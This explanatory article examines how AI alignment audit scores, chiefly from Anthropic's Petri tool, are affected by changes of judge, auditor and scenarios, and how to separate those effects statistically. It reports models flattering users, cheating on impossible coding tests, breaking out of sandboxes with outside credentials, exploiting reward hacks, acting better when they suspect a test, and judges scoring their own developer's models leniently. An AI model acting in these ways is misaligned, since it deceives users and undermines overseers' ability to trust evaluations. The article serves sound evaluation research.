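Medical reference ranges usually come from healthy people. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* describes how researchers select these people by medical history, examinations or laboratory tests. A few mistakes in this selection can distort the range. In an example from Davis and Hamilton, if three of 100 volunteers have an undetected disease, one of those three can set the lower limit.

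Language models have no equivalent of a health check, so a reference range built from them will include any common harmful behaviour. A team could include only well-behaved models, but it would need a standard of good behaviour to choose them, and it could use that standard to judge each model directly. A range from unselected models can still show that a release differs from its competitors and deserves a closer look, but not that the competitors are safe.

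Safety grades based on a comparison also depend on the choice of reference system. *AILuminate* (2025) divides the share of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's safety rules by the same share for a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good", and only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold. If the reference system breaks the rules in 10% of its responses, a system that breaks them in 12% has a ratio of 1.2 and is graded "Good". If the reference system broke them in only 2%, the same system would have a ratio of 6, which is too high for that grade.

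Medicine also uses decision thresholds, which are separate from reference ranges. Davis and Hamilton give the example of diabetes, for which the World Health Organization's diagnostic threshold is a glycated haemoglobin (a blood measure) of 6.5% or more. Researchers set such limits with data from sick people as well as healthy ones, weighing missed cases against false alarms. A comparable limit for flattery would need data on how users fare with models that have different flattery scores.

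## Comparing versions when the judge and the scenarios also change

A reference range helps to interpret a new model's score only if both were produced with the same judge and scenarios. But teams replace judges and rewrite scenarios almost as often as developers release models, so a rise in a flattery score may be due mostly to those changes rather than to the model.

### How Petri works and how it has changed

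In Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, for example, a researcher writes short scenario descriptions called seed instructions. For each seed, an auditor model invents a user, a system prompt and any tools the scenario needs, then talks to the target model over many turns. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of dimensions, such as sycophancy and deception of the user.

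The pilot study, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. Anthropic reported averages from about .15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about .44 for the worst models on "misaligned behavior", a catch-all dimension rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of seeds, because the judge scores every transcript on nearly every dimension, even those unrelated to the scenario. Suppose ten of the 111 seeds invite flattery, and a model scores 8 for flattery on those and 1 on the rest. Its average is 1.63. If the team adds 70 seeds about other matters, the average falls to 1.39, although the model flatters as much as before. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores to compare models, not as absolute measures.

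In Anthropic's preliminary experiments, scores from two runs of the same judge on the same transcripts typically had a correlation of .75 to .85. Among the judges, o4-mini gave lower misalignment scores than the others and tended to use only the two ends of the scale. GPT-5 was more lenient than the other judges towards three OpenAI models, including itself, but agreed more closely with those judges about other targets.

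None of these checks compares the judges' scores with human ones. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report a strong correlation between their own hand labels and scores from Bloom, a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. However, a correlation can't show whether a judge scores more harshly or leniently than people do.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, revised the existing ones and brought in new auditors and judges. A reference page titled *Petri* lists yet another line-up for the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview:

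| | 2025 pilot | Petri 2.0 release | Audit of Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 111 | 181 | Probably the same 181 |
| Auditors | The same five models as the judges | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| Judges | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

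No two columns share a judge model, so two scores labelled "Petri 2.0" can come from different judges and different auditors.

When Anthropic released the third version of Petri in 2026, it said the tool had been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other developers would see the results as neutral. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 scoring dimensions, up from 36. In the pilot, the auditor could write the start of the target's reply, but by default it no longer can. So running the latest version with its default settings does not repeat an earlier audit.

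### How system cards compare versions

Developers publish most version comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a larger internal audit with the same design as Petri. The audit used about 2,100 scenario descriptions and about 4,100 investigations per target model, with Claude Mythos 5 as the judge.

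The card compares the new model with earlier ones, including Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It lists the same number of investigations for every model and names one judge. This suggests that Anthropic reran the earlier models instead of copying their old scores, though it doesn't say so outright in the card. Rerunning them is the soundest approach, because a strict or lenient judge then affects every model's scores.

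Scores from different cards still can't be compared directly. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 2.3 on overall misaligned behaviour in its own audit in July. The September card tested the same model, so if its score there differs from 2.3 by more than chance, the assessment has changed.

Mythos 5 was also one of the models it judged. If it scored its own transcripts too favourably, the new model would look worse by comparison than it should. A second judge from another developer would help show whether this happened.

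### Separating the model from the judge and the scenarios

A published score can change when the target model, the judge or the scenarios change. The auditor counts as part of the scenarios here because it writes most of what the target reads. In early experiments with Petri, a different auditor system prompt led o4-mini to draw out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditors did. This difference did not appear in the published pilot.

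Suppose the old judge gave the old model a flattery score of 3.0, and a new judge gives the new model 3.8 on the same scenarios, an apparent rise of 0.8. The team then has the new judge score the old model's saved transcripts and gets 3.6. The change of judge accounts for 0.6 of the rise (3.6 − 3.0), and the change of model accounts for 0.2 (3.8 − 3.6).

This split assumes that the two judges differ by the same amount on both models. If the old judge is still available, the team can check this by having it score the new model. A score of 3.2 would confirm the split. But if the old judge gave the new model 3.6, flattery would have risen by 0.6 according to the old judge and 0.2 according to the new one. Subtracting an average can't settle that disagreement, so someone would have to read the transcripts.

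If the scenarios change as well, the team needs one more score:

| Model | Judge | Scenarios | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 3.0 | |
| Old | New | Old | 3.6 | 0.6 from the judge |
| Old | New | New | 4.1 | 0.5 from the scenarios |
| New | New | New | 4.3 | 0.2 from the model |

The second row requires only saved transcripts, but the third requires running the old model again, which becomes impossible once its developer withdraws it. Without the third row, the team could say only that the changes to the scenarios and the model together added 0.7.

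### What more realistic scenarios do to scores

Many recent changes to Petri's scenarios aim at realism, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tested two such changes on ten models: rewritten seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, signs that the target recognised the test fell by a median of 47% among Claude models.

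Scores for misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several models scored lower on taking drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the rewritten scenarios placed the opportunity for misconduct later and surrounded it with routine material, so some models missed it. This probably explains the drop. A team that tested an old model on the old scenarios and a new model on the new ones could have mistaken the lower scores for better behaviour.

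Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing an LLM judge an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and asking which was the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. The audits used five scenarios that gave a coding model an impossible test to pass and told it not to alter the test. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

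The added realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but with wide error bars. These results give some reassurance to anyone comparing scores from before and after such a change, but with 50 audits per condition and a model that cheats about half the time, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 20 percentage points either way. Kissane and colleagues also caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, in a test.

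Using real materials was not enough to make an implausible scenario realistic. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, real materials alone left the win rate near zero against a mixed set of real conversations. Rewriting the scenario alone raised the win rate to 15%, and doing both raised it to 19%. Claude Opus 4.5 also produced more realistic audits than the smaller Haiku 4.5, so replacing the auditor changes the scenarios even if every seed stays the same.

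More realistic scenarios can also affect models differently. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor revised each message after the target model criticised its realism. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but fell slightly for GPT-5.5. When scores move in different directions, no single correction for the new scenarios is right for every model.

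### Anchor sets, overlapping judges and shared scenarios

A team can compare versions directly by rerunning every old model with the new judge and scenarios. If that is too expensive or an old model is no longer available, the team needs something that stays fixed between versions.

Every judge scores the same fixed transcripts, called the anchor set, and the team subtracts the difference between the old and new judges' averages on this set from the new scores. Suppose the judges' differences on single transcripts have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 anchors, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1 points, so its 95% interval is about 0.2 points either way. That is as large as the model's real change in the example above. The team would need 400 anchors to halve the interval.

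Anchors should cover the whole scale, because judge versions can differ more at some levels than at others. They also become dated. Anthropic's September card says that its audits seldom start from saved sessions, partly because one model's transcripts are unlike those a newer model would produce. For the same reason, a shift measured on old transcripts may not hold for new ones. The team should add transcripts from each new model while the old judge can still score them.

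Teams can also link versions by keeping some of the same judges. If a panel consists of judges A, B and C, the team can replace A with D for one release and keep B and C. The scores from B and C show how the models differ, and the team can estimate D's severity by comparing its scores with theirs. Petri's published panels had no such overlap. Each replacement adds error, so if every link has a standard error of 0.1, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.2 (0.1 × √4).

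Linking through shared items means comparing models on the scenarios that both versions of the instrument contain. Anthropic's September card does this for misbehaviour during training. It used a classifier to detect credential misuse on a fixed set of training environments dating back to the earliest models compared. The classifier flagged less than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%. Comparing that figure with the older models' rates on the fixed set would have suggested a sharp deterioration.

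A team can also use the shared scenarios to convert scores on new scenarios to the old scale. If several models average 3.2 on the shared scenarios and 4.0 on the new ones, the new scenarios draw 0.8 points more flattery, and the team can subtract 0.8 from a score on the new set. This works only if the difference is about the same for every model. The results for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models make that doubtful.

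Each method can fail when a provider withdraws a model:

| Link | If the old judge is no longer available | If the old model is no longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | Works only if the old judge has already scored the anchors | Still works for a change of judge, but can't show the effect of new scenarios |
| Overlapping judges | Fails if none of the remaining judges has scored the old model | Works if the team saved the old model's transcripts |
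| Shared scenarios | The new judge has to score the old model's transcripts again | Covers only the scenarios that the old model has already faced |

Saving every transcript with its prompts and settings protects against most of these failures. Including an open-weight model among the judges also helps, because its developer can't withdraw a copy that the team has downloaded. The team still has to keep the software and settings the same.

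### Whether a change is larger than the error

After removing the shifts caused by the judge and the scenarios, the team still has to ask whether the remaining change is larger than measurement error. The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax described a widely used test in 1991, to decide whether a patient had really changed during therapy:

reliable change index = (new score − old score) / (√2 × SD × √(1 − reliability))

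The standard error of measurement is SD × √(1 − reliability). The √2 is there because both scores contain error. If the true score has not changed, the index will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

Suppose flattery scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 across models and a reliability of .80. The standard error of measurement is then 0.36, and the standard error of a difference is 0.51. A rise of 0.9 gives a reliable change index of 1.78, which is below the threshold of 1.96. A change would have to be at least 0.99 to count as reliable. This does not show that the model stayed the same, because the 95% interval for the true change runs from about −0.1 to 1.9.

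A therapist usually tests a patient once before treatment and once after, so the error estimate has to come from other people's scores. Language models can take the same test many times in fresh conversations, without remembering the last attempt. A team can therefore measure the error for each version directly:

standard error of the change = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation across complete runs of the instrument, and n is the number of runs per version. If each version has ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between versions is 0.13, and a rise of 0.9 is almost seven times as large.

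The smaller error term covers the randomness in the model's replies and the judge's scores, but all ten runs use the same 20 scenarios, so the result shows only that the new version flatters more on those scenarios. To claim that it flatters more in situations of that kind, the team should calculate the change for each scenario and measure how much the changes vary. If the 20 changes have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.34 (1.5 / √20), and the rise is 2.7 times the standard error. That still exceeds the threshold of 2.09 for 20 scenarios, but by much less. More runs would not help much if the model's change really does vary between scenarios.

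The 2,775 scores per model in Petri's pilot came from 111 seeds, so an interval that treated the scores as independent would be too narrow.

Testing many dimensions creates false alarms, just like comparing a long profile with reference ranges. With 38 independent dimensions, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 86%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required index from 1.96 to about 3.2. In the flattery example, the smallest reliable change would then be 1.6 points instead of 0.99.

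This correction is stricter than necessary when dimensions overlap, as Petri's "concerning" and "disappointing" do. A team could name a few main dimensions in advance and correct only for those. For the rest, it could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes it reports. The procedure sorts the 38 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × .05 / 38. It then reports a change for that p-value and every one before it.

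### How norms age

Even with a perfect link between instruments, a norm becomes outdated as new models arrive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how five Claude models behaved in more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. The models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox at these rates:

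| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, its rate was roughly half its predecessor's. Ten weeks later, its rate of 21% was four times the highest rate among the three newer models.

Norms go out of date faster when developers train models to avoid the behaviour that the instrument measures. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded hacks, such as guessing passwords, or left openings for them. It removed those environments from later training runs, which could explain part of the drop and would be a real improvement. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, so part of the drop may come from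 recognising the test.

Petri's seeds are public, so there is also a risk that models learn those particular scenarios. A team can check for this by testing the old and new models on both the public scenarios and a new set that it keeps private. If, for example, the flattery score falls from 4.0 to 2.0 on the public scenarios but only from 4.0 to 3.5 on the private ones, most of the improvement is limited to scenarios that developers could have seen.

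A team also has to decide whether its norm should stay fixed or move with the market. A fixed norm always uses the same models, for example those available in 2026. A rolling norm uses recent models, such as all those released in the past 12 months. Suppose a model scores 3.0 for flattery in 2028, and that models in general have become less flattering by then:

| | Fixed 2026 norm | Rolling norm in 2028 |
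|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Percentile of a score of 3.0 | 25 | 73 |

The model flatters less than most models did in 2026 but more than most of its current competitors, so its relative standing depends on the comparison group. Intelligence tests have the same problem because average performance in the United States rose by about three IQ points per decade for much of the twentieth century. Publishers therefore periodically test a new sample and reset the average score to 100.

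A fixed norm is better for tracking progress, but it stops distinguishing between new models once nearly all of them fall below its first percentile. A rolling norm still distinguishes between them but can hide a change that they share. If every developer's models became more flattering at the same rate, each could keep its percentile. Publishing raw scores and both percentiles avoids this, provided that the team lists the dates and models for each norm.

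To maintain a rolling norm, the team needs a rule for which models enter and leave, and has to score every model in it with the current judge at each update. To maintain a fixed norm, the team has to link it to every later judge. If the team has saved the reference models' transcripts, each new judge can score those transcripts directly, which avoids a long chain of corrections. Saved transcripts can't show how those models would have responded to new scenarios, so the team has to keep the original scenarios or rebuild the norm with models that are still available.
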